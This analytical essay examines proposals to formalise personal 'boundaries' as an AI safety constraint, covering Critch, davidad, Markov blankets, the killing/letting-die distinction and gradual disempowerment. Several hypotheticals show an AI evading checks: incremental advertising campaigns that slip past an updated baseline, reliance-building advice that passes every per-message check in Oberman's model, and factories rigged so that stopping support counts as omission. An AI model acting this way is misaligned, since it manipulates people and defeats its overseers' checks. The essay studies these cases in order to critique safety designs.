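One researcher noticed that φ was a problem after proposing to implement Critch's definition with neural networks. The plan was to test it in Lenia, a simulated world in which blob-like patterns glide about and hold their shape. If φ covers only worlds that contain a lone glider in empty space, many ways of dividing such a world will leak very little because so little happens in it, and most of them have nothing to do with the glider. These accidental boundaries disappear if φ also includes worlds where the glider dodges bullets. But somebody has to choose which dangers to include,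 and it would seem perverse to give much weight to histories in which everything decays into noise. The researcher concluded that the choice was subjective and gave up on the plan.

To give a useful answer, φ has to spread its weight over situations that did not happen but might have, and someone has to choose those situations. A defender of Critch might object that we don't choose φ, because the laws of physics and the state of the world fix the true probabilities. This objection fails if the description is too complete. Suppose the laws are deterministic and φ puts all its weight on the actual starting state. Then nothing is uncertain, every mutual information is zero, and every division of the world is a perfect boundary, including one that runs through the middle of Ruth. Abram Demski (2023) makes a similar point in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, where he says that any set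 of variables is trivially a Markov blanket once a model contains complete information.

Choosing φ isn't the same as deciding who is entitled to what. For a cell, a biologist could reasonably use the range of conditions in which the cell usually lives. But people usually live among landlords, police officers and, for much of history, slave owners, so an AI that learned φ from those conditions would learn to expect many of the things people object to.

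### Prodding instead of watching

The researcher who raised the problem also suggested fixing it by replacing frequencies with experiments. In the one-bit example, if an experimenter sets E to 1, the internal state becomes 1 a fifth of the time. If she sets E to 0, it never does. These results are the same for every row of the table, including the bottom one. To get an answer in bits, she can take the highest infiltration that any frequency of E could produce, which is about 0.114 bits and occurs when E is 1 about 38% of the time. Engineers call this maximum the channel's capacity, and it depends on how the internal state responds to E, not on how often E is actually 1.

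This repair is modelled on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which uses experiments to find out which parts of a system make decisions. In the paper, an agent is roughly something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Its smallest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares that can try to go left or right. The squares are icy, so it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left most of the time, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it changes direction. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adjust if someone widened the pipe.

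This is an improvement because it distinguishes a boundary that withstands interference from one that nothing has tested yet. But the experimenter still has to decide which interventions to consider. If she may set the environment to "bullet in flight", human skin barely counts as a boundary. The proposed answer is to consider only interventions that correspond to stable mechanisms in the world, such as a gun in Lenia that keeps firing in random directions. This is less arbitrary than picking φ by taste, because one can look for mechanisms in the world. It leaves open how much pressure from those mechanisms a boundary must survive to count as one.

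Where an agent ends can also depend on how early the experimenter intervenes. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater someone converts into a cooler. The thermostat carries on as before and makes the room worse, so by their test it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same is true of most AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method based on reward, because the system's policy is frozen after training and would not adapt, while the training process would. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals, and they are probably right. But someone who wants to protect an agent by drawing a boundary around it would have to draw two quite different lines, depending on whether the experiment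 allows for redesign.

### Which variables count?

Experiments also need variables to work on. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, an AI system consists of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of the system contains two agents with different aims, while a coarser model contains only one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that which agents are discovered depends on the variables in the model.

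Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this to agency in general. They start from a common account of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts what it does to pursue them. They argue that for each condition, an observer has to make a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. For boundaries, they use the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may be part of how they act and perceive, or one more object in the room. In software, an observer can draw the boundary around a whole learning program, including its random number generator, or around the last few layers of its neural network. Moving the boundary can change important quantities, including the best available policy.

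*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a matter of perspective, so it could no longer be an objective feature of a system. The paper looks instead for classes of information processing that systems have or lack regardless of who observes them. The objection correctly describes a consequence of frame-dependence, but it gives no reason to think Abel and colleagues are wrong. The consequence may also be less serious than it sounds. A car's speed depends on a frame of reference, yet everyone who measures it against the road gets the same number. Observers who agree on their variables could likewise agree about boundaries, though agreeing on those variables is much harder than agreeing to measure speed against the road.

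Without some such agreement there are far too many boundaries. In a network of variables linked by cause and effect, the Markov blanket of any set consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, so every set has one. Ruth has a blanket, but so do her left arm, Ruth together with Omar, and Ruth together with her beans. Even Beck and Ramstead (2025), who are enthusiasts for the method, write in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* that a blanket indicates a possible way of partitioning a system into two interacting parts, "and nothing else".

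Some sensible criteria can narrow the set of candidates. Beck and Ramstead favour partitions that make the behaviour of the whole as simple as possible to describe, which should select Ruth over Ruth-plus-beans. Critch's requirement that the system make decisions to keep itself going excludes cups and rocks, but not tumours or criminal gangs, which are also good at keeping themselves going.

Even when people agree on what the system is, the line between acting and perceiving can be hard to place. Scott Garrabrant, commenting on Critch's definition, doubted that boundaries divide neatly into A and P, since both sides or neither may control some features. Skin temperature, for example, depends on both blood and sunshine. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls more of it, using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. That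 would produce a division, but Garrabrant found it too approximate for his taste.

### Agents that move

Demski's post is mainly about a different worry, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a causal model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and one of Omar's sheep may bolt left or right when a dog barks. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, chosen before anyone knows which way the sheep will go. If the blanket encloses both paths, it contains a lot of empty air. If it encloses neither, the sheep leaves it as soon as the sheep moves. The problem is general because almost anything worth calling an agent responds to its surroundings. A modeler could give the sheep its own variable wherever it goes, but would first have to identify the sheep without the blanket's help.

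John Wentworth replied that this relies on too narrow an idea of a blanket. The variables can be quantities, such as the temperature at the surface of the skin, that one can in principle calculate from the physics wherever the skin is. They need not be fixed places in the model. Demski accepted the reply and marked his argument as resting on an unnecessary assumption. Eisenstat was partly satisfied. Demski still worried that variables defined so freely may have no clear place in a causal model, and Critch needs causes and effects to call one part of the boundary input and another part output. A commenter proposed building a simplified causal model on top of the detailed one, so that interventions on one match interventions on the other, and this may well work.

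Beck and Ramstead have since shown that software can follow some moving boundaries. Their algorithm labels each small element of a system as inside, boundary or environment, and lets the labels change over time. In simple simulations it correctly labelled the parts of a Newton's cradle (the desk toy with swinging steel balls), a burning fuse and a cell. The fuse matters because its flame moves and constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings, as living things do. Eisenstat's objection therefore looks like a technical problem that researchers are solving, and it had little to do with who is entitled to what. The fuse does bear on that question, because the algorithm finds a boundary there that nobody wants an AI to protect.

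### Maps and requirements

Philosophers had already warned against expecting too much from Markov blankets. The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses them in his free-energy principle, a theory of how living things and other self-organising systems persist, and some of his followers have used them to settle where a mind or an organism ends. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues reply that this confuses two ideas. What they call a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a statistical model that a scientist can use to work out which variables to ignore. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a boundary in the world. Moving from the model to the world requires extra premises, and Bruineberg and colleagues think most of what is credited to the mathematics comes from those premises.

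This criticism is harder to apply to Critch, because he rejects Friston's assumption that organisms minimise free energy, and his variables are meant to describe the world in full detail, not to summarise it. But his argument has a similar gap at a later step. Low infiltration is a fact about variables under a distribution. To conclude from it that an AI should leave something alone, he also needs a premise about which separations matter.

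The same gap appears in practice when software is used to find agents without a description of what an agent looks like. In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Gunnar Zarncke (2025) simulated a few simple controllers in a shared environment and gave his program only unlabelled numbers. The program groups variables that carry information about one another, then tests whether each group is separate from the rest, allowing a small leak, ε. If the groups fail, it tries again with fewer groups.

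It found agents, but not always the ones a person would have counted. Controllers that shared resources or otherwise interacted quickly merged into a single agent. Several solar panels in different places also came out as one agent, since they all responded identically to the sun. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first but later thought it made sense. It does make sense as a compact way to describe behaviour, but it is alarming if the aim is to protect individuals. If a program merged Ruth and Omar, who share a well, it would treat anything Omar did to Ruth as happening within a single agent.

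These results come from a small simulation with an early program, and Zarncke says it can't yet find agents in real-world data. It needs a great many samples, misclassifies variables that rarely change, and can go wrong if it misses a common cause. He reasons that some method must exist because people manage to pick out agents in messy surroundings, which is a fair reason for optimism about detection. But people who pick out Ruth and Omar as two agents have spent their lives caring about individual human beings, and a program that had to match their answers would need some basis for drawing two boundaries rather than one.

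*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati 2026) proposes using Beck and Ramstead's algorithm in product design to work out what kind of surface an object should have. Possati objects that the algorithm finds whichever Markov blanket the data best support, with no guidance about what the blanket should mean or do. He therefore adds a list of requirements and penalises solutions that violate them. When the data are weak, the requirements largely determine which kind of surface the algorithm selects, and when the data are completely uninformative, they determine it entirely. This is acceptable for a cup, because a designer is entitled to want a handle. An AI safety researcher who resolved unclear human boundaries in this way would have to specify what the boundaries are for, and people disagree about that much more than they do about what cups are for.

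### The electrician and the landlord

Critch himself relies on something besides bits in an everyday example from *Part 3b*, in which an electrician comes to repair the wiring in your home. The outside world is generally not supposed to affect your home much except through your decisions, so the electrician may come in if you say so, or if your landlord does and your agreement allows it. He may fix the thermostat but not rig it to send messages to your mother from your email account.

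These are sensible judgements, and counting bits could not have produced them. An invited electrician and a burglar with the same toolbox can walk through the same door and cause the same changes inside. Whether the landlord's permission is enough depends on the lease. Critch calls the rules in this example "very approximate supposed-to's" and says they are why he defined boundaries as approximate. But in his formulas a boundary is approximate because some information leaks through it, whereas the electrician's limits are approximate because people tolerate small liberties, such as a joke about a phone call he overheard. An AI could not learn which liberties people tolerate by measuring leakage.

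An AI could use detection to learn where a separation lies and, once someone has chosen the variables and the reference distribution, how much influence passes through it. This would be very useful for cells, and for human bodies in most circumstances, because hardly anyone disputes that those separations should stay. Detection would not show whether a separation should be kept. A good detector could easily find a prison wall, which blocks influence in both directions better than most front doors do, but whether the AI should help guard the wall or open the gate depends on who is inside and why.

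## Compared with what is a boundary crossed?

Even a program that drew Ruth's boundary in the right place would need a rule for which events cross it. Davidad proposed one in January 2024, in the comments on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*. A reader had asked what "piercing" a membrane means and listed seven awkward cases. Davidad replied with a definition and a verdict on each case.

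Davidad's definition uses a detailed physical model of the world and an abstract model that simplifies it. In the abstract model, the outside influences a person only through certain channels, such as the senses. An act pierces the person's boundary if it makes the abstract model predict worse than it would have without the act. A simplified model makes mistakes even when nobody interferes with anyone, so davidad counts only its excess error, which is how much worse it predicts than the best model that uses the same variables but lets the outside influence the person through any channel.

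Davidad doesn't say how to measure error, but a natural choice is surprise, which is −log₂ *p* bits for a model that gave probability *p* to what happened. Then

excess error = surprise of the abstract model − surprise of the best unrestricted model

piercing = excess error with the act − excess error without it

and an act pierces the boundary if the second quantity is above zero. This rule catches the constant leak of gas into a house that Critch's infiltration misses. If the abstract model describes people who breathe ordinary air, it will predict the occupants' health badly every day, and the leak counts.

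To apply the rule, someone has to specify what is expected of a person in the abstract model and what would have happened without the act. For the first, davidad repeatedly appeals to what is typical, which is a normality baseline. For the second, davidad takes the world as the AI finds it, regardless of who made it that way. This amounts to a status-quo baseline when things would otherwise have gone on as they were.

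### Seven verdicts

| The act | Does it pierce? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting someone by speaking | Probably not | Speech arrives through the senses in the usual way |
| Destroying someone's food sources | Almost surely not | Other goals, added separately, must cover this |
| Withholding a cure from a dying person | Definitely not | Failing to help has no counterfactual impact |
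| Sealing someone's house in concrete | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
| Giving someone food they would have bought | Probably not | They have the usual control over whether to accept |
| Offering a bad trade to someone swayed by another's advert | Definitely not | The offer exploits a weakness without creating it |
| Showing them the advert | Maybe | It depends on whether the advert works as adverts typically do |

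Using what is typical as the baseline gives sensible answers in several of these cases. Davidad sees no basic difference between sound and touch, since both are physical. He asks whether an influence takes a route that the abstract model includes, as ordinary talk does and a noise that damages the ear doesn't. Lakin would usually tell a distracted person to become less distractible, but he makes an exception for an airhorn blown in someone's ear, because "as a society we collectively agree" to blame whoever blew it. Davidad's rule leads to the same conclusion about the airhorn but doesn't depend on social agreement.

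The rule also helps with a puzzle from the same discussion. Cells often let viruses in much as they let in nutrients, and the puzzle is how to explain why only the virus violates the boundary without appealing to what the cell prefers. A model of a healthy cell will predict what the cell does with sugar, but not that it fills up with copies of a virus. This works only because the model describes healthy cells. If biologists had built it from tissue in which nearly every cell was infected, it would predict the copies too.

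Davidad's verdict on the cure is harder to accept. One reader asked whether he was sure of it even if the disease was about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent that. An AI that only respects boundaries can leave the disease alone, but one that defends them would have to treat it as an intruder or explain why not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a similar pair of cases from James Rachels, which philosophers have long argued over. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaved no better than Smith, but on davidad's rule only Smith pierces a boundary. A minimal safety rule doesn't have to capture every wrong, but an AI that foresaw accidents better than people do could be in Jones's position very often.

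### A prisoner and more concrete

Suppose the abstract model gives everyone a 0.9 chance of going out on any given day. Ruth is free and goes out nine days in ten, so the unrestricted model can't improve on this figure, and the excess error is zero. Then an AI seals her house in concrete, and she stays in. The abstract model gave that a probability of 0.1, so its surprise is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The unrestricted model accounts for the concrete and predicts with certainty that she will stay in, so its surprise is zero. The excess error has risen from zero to about 3.3 bits a day, and the AI has pierced her boundary.

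A kidnapper has already locked Omar in his house. Before the AI does anything, Omar's excess error is 3.3 bits a day. If the AI then pours concrete around the house, the figure is still 3.3 bits. Davidad accepts this result, writing that if someone is "already effectively imprisoned", more concrete would create no additional error.

His rule does better than a plain comparison with the existing state of affairs. Suppose the kidnapper was going to release Omar on Friday and the AI pours the concrete on Thursday. Omar is as confined on Thursday as he was on Wednesday, but he would have been free from Friday on, and davidad's word "counterfactually" brings that into the comparison. The rule runs into trouble when the captivity would have continued anyway. If two captors each put a padlock on the door, each could truthfully say that Omar would have been just as confined without him.

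Nozick's slave owner benefits from the same kind of comparison when people compare his proposal with the usual morning beating. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work on coercion since Nozick has looked at how the victim's situation changes. One could instead look at what the coercer does. In Omar's case, that would mean asking who is keeping the door shut, and both captors are. But a prison guard also keeps a door shut, so anyone who took this approach would have to say which guards are entitled to do so.

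Another option is to measure levels instead of changes. Omar's 3.3 bits would then count against the state of the world every day, whoever caused them. This would suit davidad's night watchman, which has to keep every citizen's score near zero. It would give the AI a reason to break down Omar's door, but also the same reason to release a convicted murderer. Designers could exempt lawful imprisonment, but then the AI would need to know which imprisonments are lawful, and perhaps which laws are just.

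*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also works with levels, but it measures human power instead of looking for crossings. It defines a person's power as the capability to bring about whatever conditions they might want, so the AI doesn't need to know what they actually want. Omar has little power both before and after the concrete, and an AI with this objective would have a reason to free him. However, the calculation relies on a model of human behaviour, which can include people's expectations of one another and the social norms behind them. So what counts as normal can still affect the answer.

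It affects davidad's answer even more, because designers must choose a source for the 0.9. Suppose they estimate it from a whole population, in which free people go out nine days in ten and confined people never do. The table gives the average excess error per day.

| Share of people confined | Model's chance of going out | Error for a free person | Error for a sealed-in person | Effect of sealing in a free person |
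|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | +3.32 bits |
| Half | 0.45 | 0.65 bits | 0.86 bits | +0.21 bits |
| Eight in ten | 0.18 | 1.79 bits | 0.29 bits | −1.50 bits |

Sealing Ruth in barely changes the error when half the population is confined, and it reduces the error when eight in ten are, because it makes her more typical. Unlocking a captive's door would raise the error by the same 1.50 bits, so by this measure the rescuer, not the captor, pierces a boundary. An AI could make this mistake if it learned what is typical for women in a society that kept most of them indoors.

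A defender of the rule will say that the designers used the wrong data and should have modelled free people. I think almost everyone would agree, and the choice is easy when it concerns walking out of one's own front door. But the designers would be choosing that data because people ought to be able to leave their houses, and they can't learn that by counting how many do.

### How much manipulation is normal?

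Advertising raises the same problem, but here people disagree about the standard. On davidad's account, an AI that shows someone an advert doesn't violate their boundary if the abstract model of typical human interactions describes the advert's effect well. An unprecedented superstimulus, a signal far more compelling than anything people normally meet, would violate it. But he adds that existing patterns in advertising are "already pretty bad", and he calls this a weak point of the concept.

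To see how weak this is, suppose that 2% of people would buy some useless gadget if nobody pressed them, and that an AI's advert raises this to 30%. The excess error is about 0.83 bits per person when measured against a model of people who have seen no such advertising. But if other companies' adverts had already raised the figure to 30%, and the designers built the abstract model from those customers, the excess error is zero, so the AI may manipulate people as much as the earlier adverts did.

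The AI can also go further by moving gradually. If it raises the figure by one percentage point with each campaign, and the designers update the model of typical behaviour after each one, it needs 28 campaigns to get from 2% to 30%. No campaign produces an excess error above 0.004 bits, and together they produce about 0.02 bits, a fortieth of the excess error from a single jump. The designers could prevent this by never updating the model, but people's habits also change for good reasons, and a model of shoppers from 1950 would classify every mobile phone as an intrusion.

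Davidad suggests extra rules here rather than a repair to the baseline. The simplest would forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Isolated AIs of roughly human ability would inspect each proposed action and reject any that they could interpret as a meaningful message. This might work for a system that designs power stations, but it would rule out an assistant whose purpose is to talk to people. His alternative is a criterion for deception, but an AI would have to model what people believe to apply it, and he doubts that science can fully describe human minds in terms of beliefs. He asks for more proposals, which seems the right response.

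### Is stopping an intrusion?

The comparison becomes even harder when people come to depend on an AI over time. In the commenter's case on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the AI stops running the economy that people have come to depend on. It is hard to find any piercing here by davidad's rule, because stopping looks like a failure to help, and a model of typical human beings already predicts that they starve without food.

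Whether stopping leaves people worse off depends on what their situation is compared with. Compared with yesterday, when they had food and electricity, they have lost nearly everything. Compared with what happens if the AI does nothing from today on, they have lost nothing, because doing nothing is what the AI has chosen. Compared with a world in which nobody had built the AI, they have lost the farms, factories and skills they would have kept.

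Moral philosophers discuss a smaller version of this problem in medicine, which is whether a doctor who turns off a ventilator kills the patient or lets the patient die. Jeff McMahan hoped to find empirical criteria for the distinction, and in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) he proposed a test for such cases. Roughly, an agent lets a person die if the person depends on further aid from the agent, the agent withdraws that aid while it is still in progress, and the agent didn't cause the person's need for it.

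The AI fails the last condition of McMahan's 1993 test, because people wouldn't need its help if it hadn't taken over their work. So it can't use the test to show that it merely let them die. This answer to the commenter doesn't depend on a promise, as Lakin's charge of theft does.

McMahan later changed his mind about that condition, as Persson and Savulescu (2005) explain in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*. Suppose I infect you with a fatal disease, keep you alive by connecting you to my body, and then disconnect myself. On McMahan's later view, disconnecting myself only lets you die, though it also lets my earlier act of infecting you become a killing. The AI would then be to blame for having taken over the economy. But the takeover may have crossed nobody's boundary and pleased nearly everyone when it happened.

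Persson and Savulescu also object that McMahan's test isn't empirical after all. McMahan counts turning off a life-support machine as letting die only if keeping it running uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider" and the person who turns it off is the provider or is acting for the provider. An intruder who flips the same switch kills the patient. In the AI's case, the baseline again depends on entitlement, because it matters who owns the power stations. If people own them and the AI only operates them, the AI is like the intruder. If the AI has come to own them, it is withdrawing its own aid.

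McMahan accepts some odd results of his view. A man who takes fish he has bred out of his aquarium lets them die, because he was providing the water, whereas a man who takes fish out of the sea kills them. People in a fully automated economy would be like the aquarium fish, because AI systems would be providing what they need to live. If the systems withdrew that support, they would be letting people die rather than killing them.

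Persson and Savulescu define letting something happen without appealing to ownership or a theory of entitlement. You let something happen if it would also have happened had you made no decision, for instance because you were unconscious. A hospital that removes a patient's feeding tube causes a change that leads to death, whereas one that doesn't replace the last bag of nutrition when it runs out lets the patient die. An AI could easily exploit this definition. If the factories run until someone stops them, an AI that stops them causes the resulting deaths. But if it has designed them to shut down each night unless it restarts them, it counts as only letting everyone die when it leaves them off in the morning.

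Persson and Savulescu can accept such results because they don't think the distinction matters morally. In their view, a mother who starves her baby lets it die, and she does wrong because she had a duty to feed it. Such results are harder to accept for someone who wants an AI to treat crossings as forbidden and omissions as allowed.

Their example of dependence suggests another way to draw the line. A machine supplies a dying patient with a drug, and the patient's body adapts to it so much that stopping the drug would quickly cause death from shock, not from the disease. They count switching off this machine as killing, because withdrawal creates a new cause of death. An economy that people have adapted to resembles the drug, except that the people weren't dying beforehand. A rule against withdrawing support from people after making them dependent on it would cover this case. The rule's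 designers would still have to say how much adaptation counts as dependence, since people adapt to every useful thing they are given.

Lakin's reply can be read similarly. He said that when Alice makes Bob a promise, she gives him something of herself and changes how he plans for the future, so breaking it takes something from him. The point about plans seems stronger to me. People who gave up farming because the AI was feeding them have changed their plans whether or not it promised to continue. But Ruth also planned her summer around the water in Omar's well, and many people would deny that years of kindness oblige him to leave the gate open forever. Telling the cases apart requires a view about when relying on someone creates a claim against them.

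### Losing control without a crossing

The AI in the commenter's story does no visible harm until it stops working. In Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), people lose control of their society while the AI systems keep working. The paper starts from the observation that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Firms need workers, and workers' wages make them customers worth serving. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order. If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to look after people.

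This can happen without anyone seizing power. An employer who keeps human managers loses business to one who doesn't. A state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think, as has happened in some countries that depend on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues stress that the drift can occur even while each AI system does its own task as specified.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say over where the economy and culture are going. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Little of this would count as piercing under davidad's rule. Dismissing a worker doesn't break through the worker's skin or senses, and buying up farmland affects people no more directly than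 destroying their food sources, which he has said is almost surely not piercing. The main exception is culture, where Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI content more seductive than any current social network. That might count as a superstimulus, unless it became normal first.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes Bales's distinction between domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, AI undermines people's power to get what they want, and in disenfranchisement, it plays the key role in deciding humanity's future. A rule against piercing boundaries is best suited to domination, but even there it would miss an AI that ruled entirely through prices and permits.

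Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a mathematical model of how control can slip away one harmless step at a time. An AI can only give advice, and a person follows it in a fraction ε of cases. That fraction changes with use:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. A message that builds reliance is slightly less helpful, so the AI gets less approval in that round, but a more reliant user approves more readily in later rounds. In Oberman's numerical example, reliance doesn't fade and each such message closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. If the AI's memory of the user and the user's reliance are both reset every fifteen rounds, the AI's best policy is never to build reliance. If they are reset every sixteen rounds, its best policy is to build some. If they are never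 reset, Oberman's formulas imply that the AI should build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time.

Suppose a safety check compares each message's influence with the person's existing reliance. Oberman proves that every message passes, however much reliance has grown, because no message can influence the person by more than the current ε. The check's baseline moves with the harm, as it does in the model of shoppers that designers update after every campaign.

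Oberman measures the loss against the person as they were at the start, without the AI. This baseline captures the drift, but he acknowledges that unassisted ability decays when people stop using it. A driver who has followed spoken directions for ten years may no longer know the way to work. The device helps her enormously compared with how she would manage now without it, but she may have lost some ability compared with the driver she would have been if she had never used it. Whether that loss matters depends on whether she had any use for the skill.

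Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with the AI assistant Claude without reading users' messages. They looked for potential disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common kind was distorted beliefs, and severe cases of it occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the other cases, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and apparently sent the AI's words unchanged. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, which fits Oberman's assumption about approval but doesn't show that reliance caused the ratings.

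Sharma and colleagues judge disempowerment by whether people's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgements and actions fit their own values, rather than by comparison with their previous habits. They argue that losing the ability to navigate by the stars isn't disempowering if one has a satellite receiver. I find this standard more convincing than typical behaviour. But the researchers could seldom observe users' values in a conversation, so they mostly measured the *potential* for harm. An AI that enforced this standard would have to learn a great deal about what each person values, and boundaries were supposed to make that unnecessary.

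Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that the larger drift is likely, objecting that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He expects resistance and political conflict to redirect events well before anyone loses everything. There is precedent for resistance, since English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers have gone on strike for rules on AI. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with AI police and soldiers could stop a revolt before it began, which partly answers his objection.

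Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions the scenario's economics. He argues that if AIs don't own anything, the income they produce goes to their owners, so humans as a group stay rich even when nobody earns a wage. He thinks the convincing versions of the scenario either involve AIs that don't really serve their owners or end with a few people holding nearly all the power. One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied to a similar criticism in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He said that even if everybody had a loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve collective problems such as an arms race. He wasn't certain of this, and asked whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

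Davidson's objection makes the danger to *all* humans look less likely, but people who own no shares have little reason to be reassured. Which side is right matters little for boundary proposals, because a few owners could acquire nearly everything through the same lawful purchases and dismissals, without piercing anyone's boundaries.

His other objection concerns the baseline directly. Kulveit and colleagues treat the transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, and Davidson replies that it might be a great improvement, because human rulers are often selfish and incompetent. In a world run by trustworthy AIs, people could easily live better than they do now, but they would decide less. People who agree on every fact about such a world could therefore still disagree about whether anyone had lost anything, depending on which of these they compare.

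Davidson also thinks that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, with AI's help. To do that, people have to notice the problems, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that many social systems have no outside reference point to measure against. They suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. The economy at least has a long record, since workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. An AI could sound an alarm when workers' share fell below a fixed level, which would be less likely to drift than a baseline reset each year. Someone would still have to justify preserving the twentieth century's division of income.

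## How far does a person's boundary reach?

A boundary drawn at the skin doesn't protect workers from losing their wages or families from becoming unable to afford land. Designers who want an AI to prevent such losses could extend people's boundaries to include a home, some land or a food supply. This would protect more, but someone would then have to decide what belongs to whom.

### From the skin outwards

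Ruth's boundary might extend to any of the following, each row adding to the one above.

| The boundary takes in | An AI may no longer | Somebody must first settle |
|---|---|---|
| Her body | Stab, poison or drag her | Almost nothing about property |
| Her home | Brick up the door or move in | Whether she, a landlord or a bank controls the house |
| Her field | Fence it off or build on it | Whether the field is hers or Omar's |
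| Her food supply | Burn or buy up the farms that feed her | What she can claim from farmers she has never met |
| Everything she cares about | Upset any of it | Whose wishes win when people care about the same thing |

A reader of *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* asked Lakin whether destroying someone's food sources would pierce their membrane. Lakin answered that it depends on how far out one can find the membranes. If they extend far enough to include property rights, they could cover the food. For another case on the reader's list, he said the answer probably depends on "how much of the law is included".

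The discussion soon raised the problem that most people depend on food that belongs to a farmer. If an AI burns the farmer's wheat, it violates his boundary but not the boundaries of the people who go hungry. The AI could avoid violating even the farmer's boundary by buying his land at a good price and leaving it unfarmed. To protect the people who eat the wheat, their boundaries would have to include some claim on his field, but then the farmer might violate their boundaries by retiring.

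Lakin decided that he didn't want to treat the piercing of a boundary as necessarily objective. He preferred to suppose that people consider an outcome a piercing, and then ask whose actions would best prevent it. Neighbours can often get by like this, but an AI would first have to know which outcomes to consider piercings.

*Boundary Violations vs Boundary Dissolution* suggests an easier way to get some of the wider protection. Violating a boundary means overriding someone's control over it on one occasion, while dissolving it means destroying their capacity for control. Injecting harmless saline into someone's arm is a violation, and injecting deadly poison is a dissolution. Stealing from a house and entering a closed country illegally are also violations, while burning the house down and overthrowing the country's government are dissolutions. Preventing dissolution matters more for keeping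 agents safe than preventing violation.

An AI can often recognise destruction without knowing who owns the property. A burnt house is no use to the owner, the tenant or the bank, so an AI that avoids burning houses doesn't need to know which of them has the best claim, except in the rare case where the owner wants the house gone. But people can also lose a home that is still standing. When a landlord changes the locks, the lease determines whether he has destroyed the tenant's control over her home or recovered his own.

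### Boundaries that people want crossed

A wider definition of boundaries also includes some that many people would be glad to see crossed. Someone who thinks software patents stop programmers from doing useful work won't want an AI to defend those patents, and someone who thinks an army drew a border unjustly through her country may want people to ignore it. They would call these boundaries spurious, which hardly anyone says about skin. Unless the designers intend to list which boundaries count, the formal definition has to distinguish a patent or an unjust border from skin.

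Critch's measure of leakage distinguishes patents from skin, but for the wrong reason. A patent office publishes the methods it protects, so anyone can read them and, in practice, copy them. The patent holder can legally object, but there is no separation for an AI to measure. There is also none around Ruth's bicycle if she has left it unlocked against the gate, yet most people would want an AI to leave the bicycle alone.

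Borders raise the same problem as prison walls. By this measure, the Berlin Wall, which stopped most people from crossing for 28 years, was a far better boundary than the border between Belgium and the Netherlands, which a walker can cross without noticing. Lakin's *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* mentions that human beings also actively work to reduce leakage, for instance by resisting viruses. This feature might help, but the Wall's guards, who had rifles and dogs, also actively worked to reduce leakage.

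Another possible test is whether the system inside would survive without its boundary. This test distinguishes skin from patents, since a person without skin dies and a software company without patents usually carries on. But it also makes the Berlin Wall as vital to East Germany as skin is to a person, because the state ceased to exist less than a year after the Wall opened. The Wall's fall would then count as contributing to a dissolution, the more serious category. Most people are rightly glad that it fell, because they care more about the people behind it than about the state that built it, but the formulas don't include that priority.

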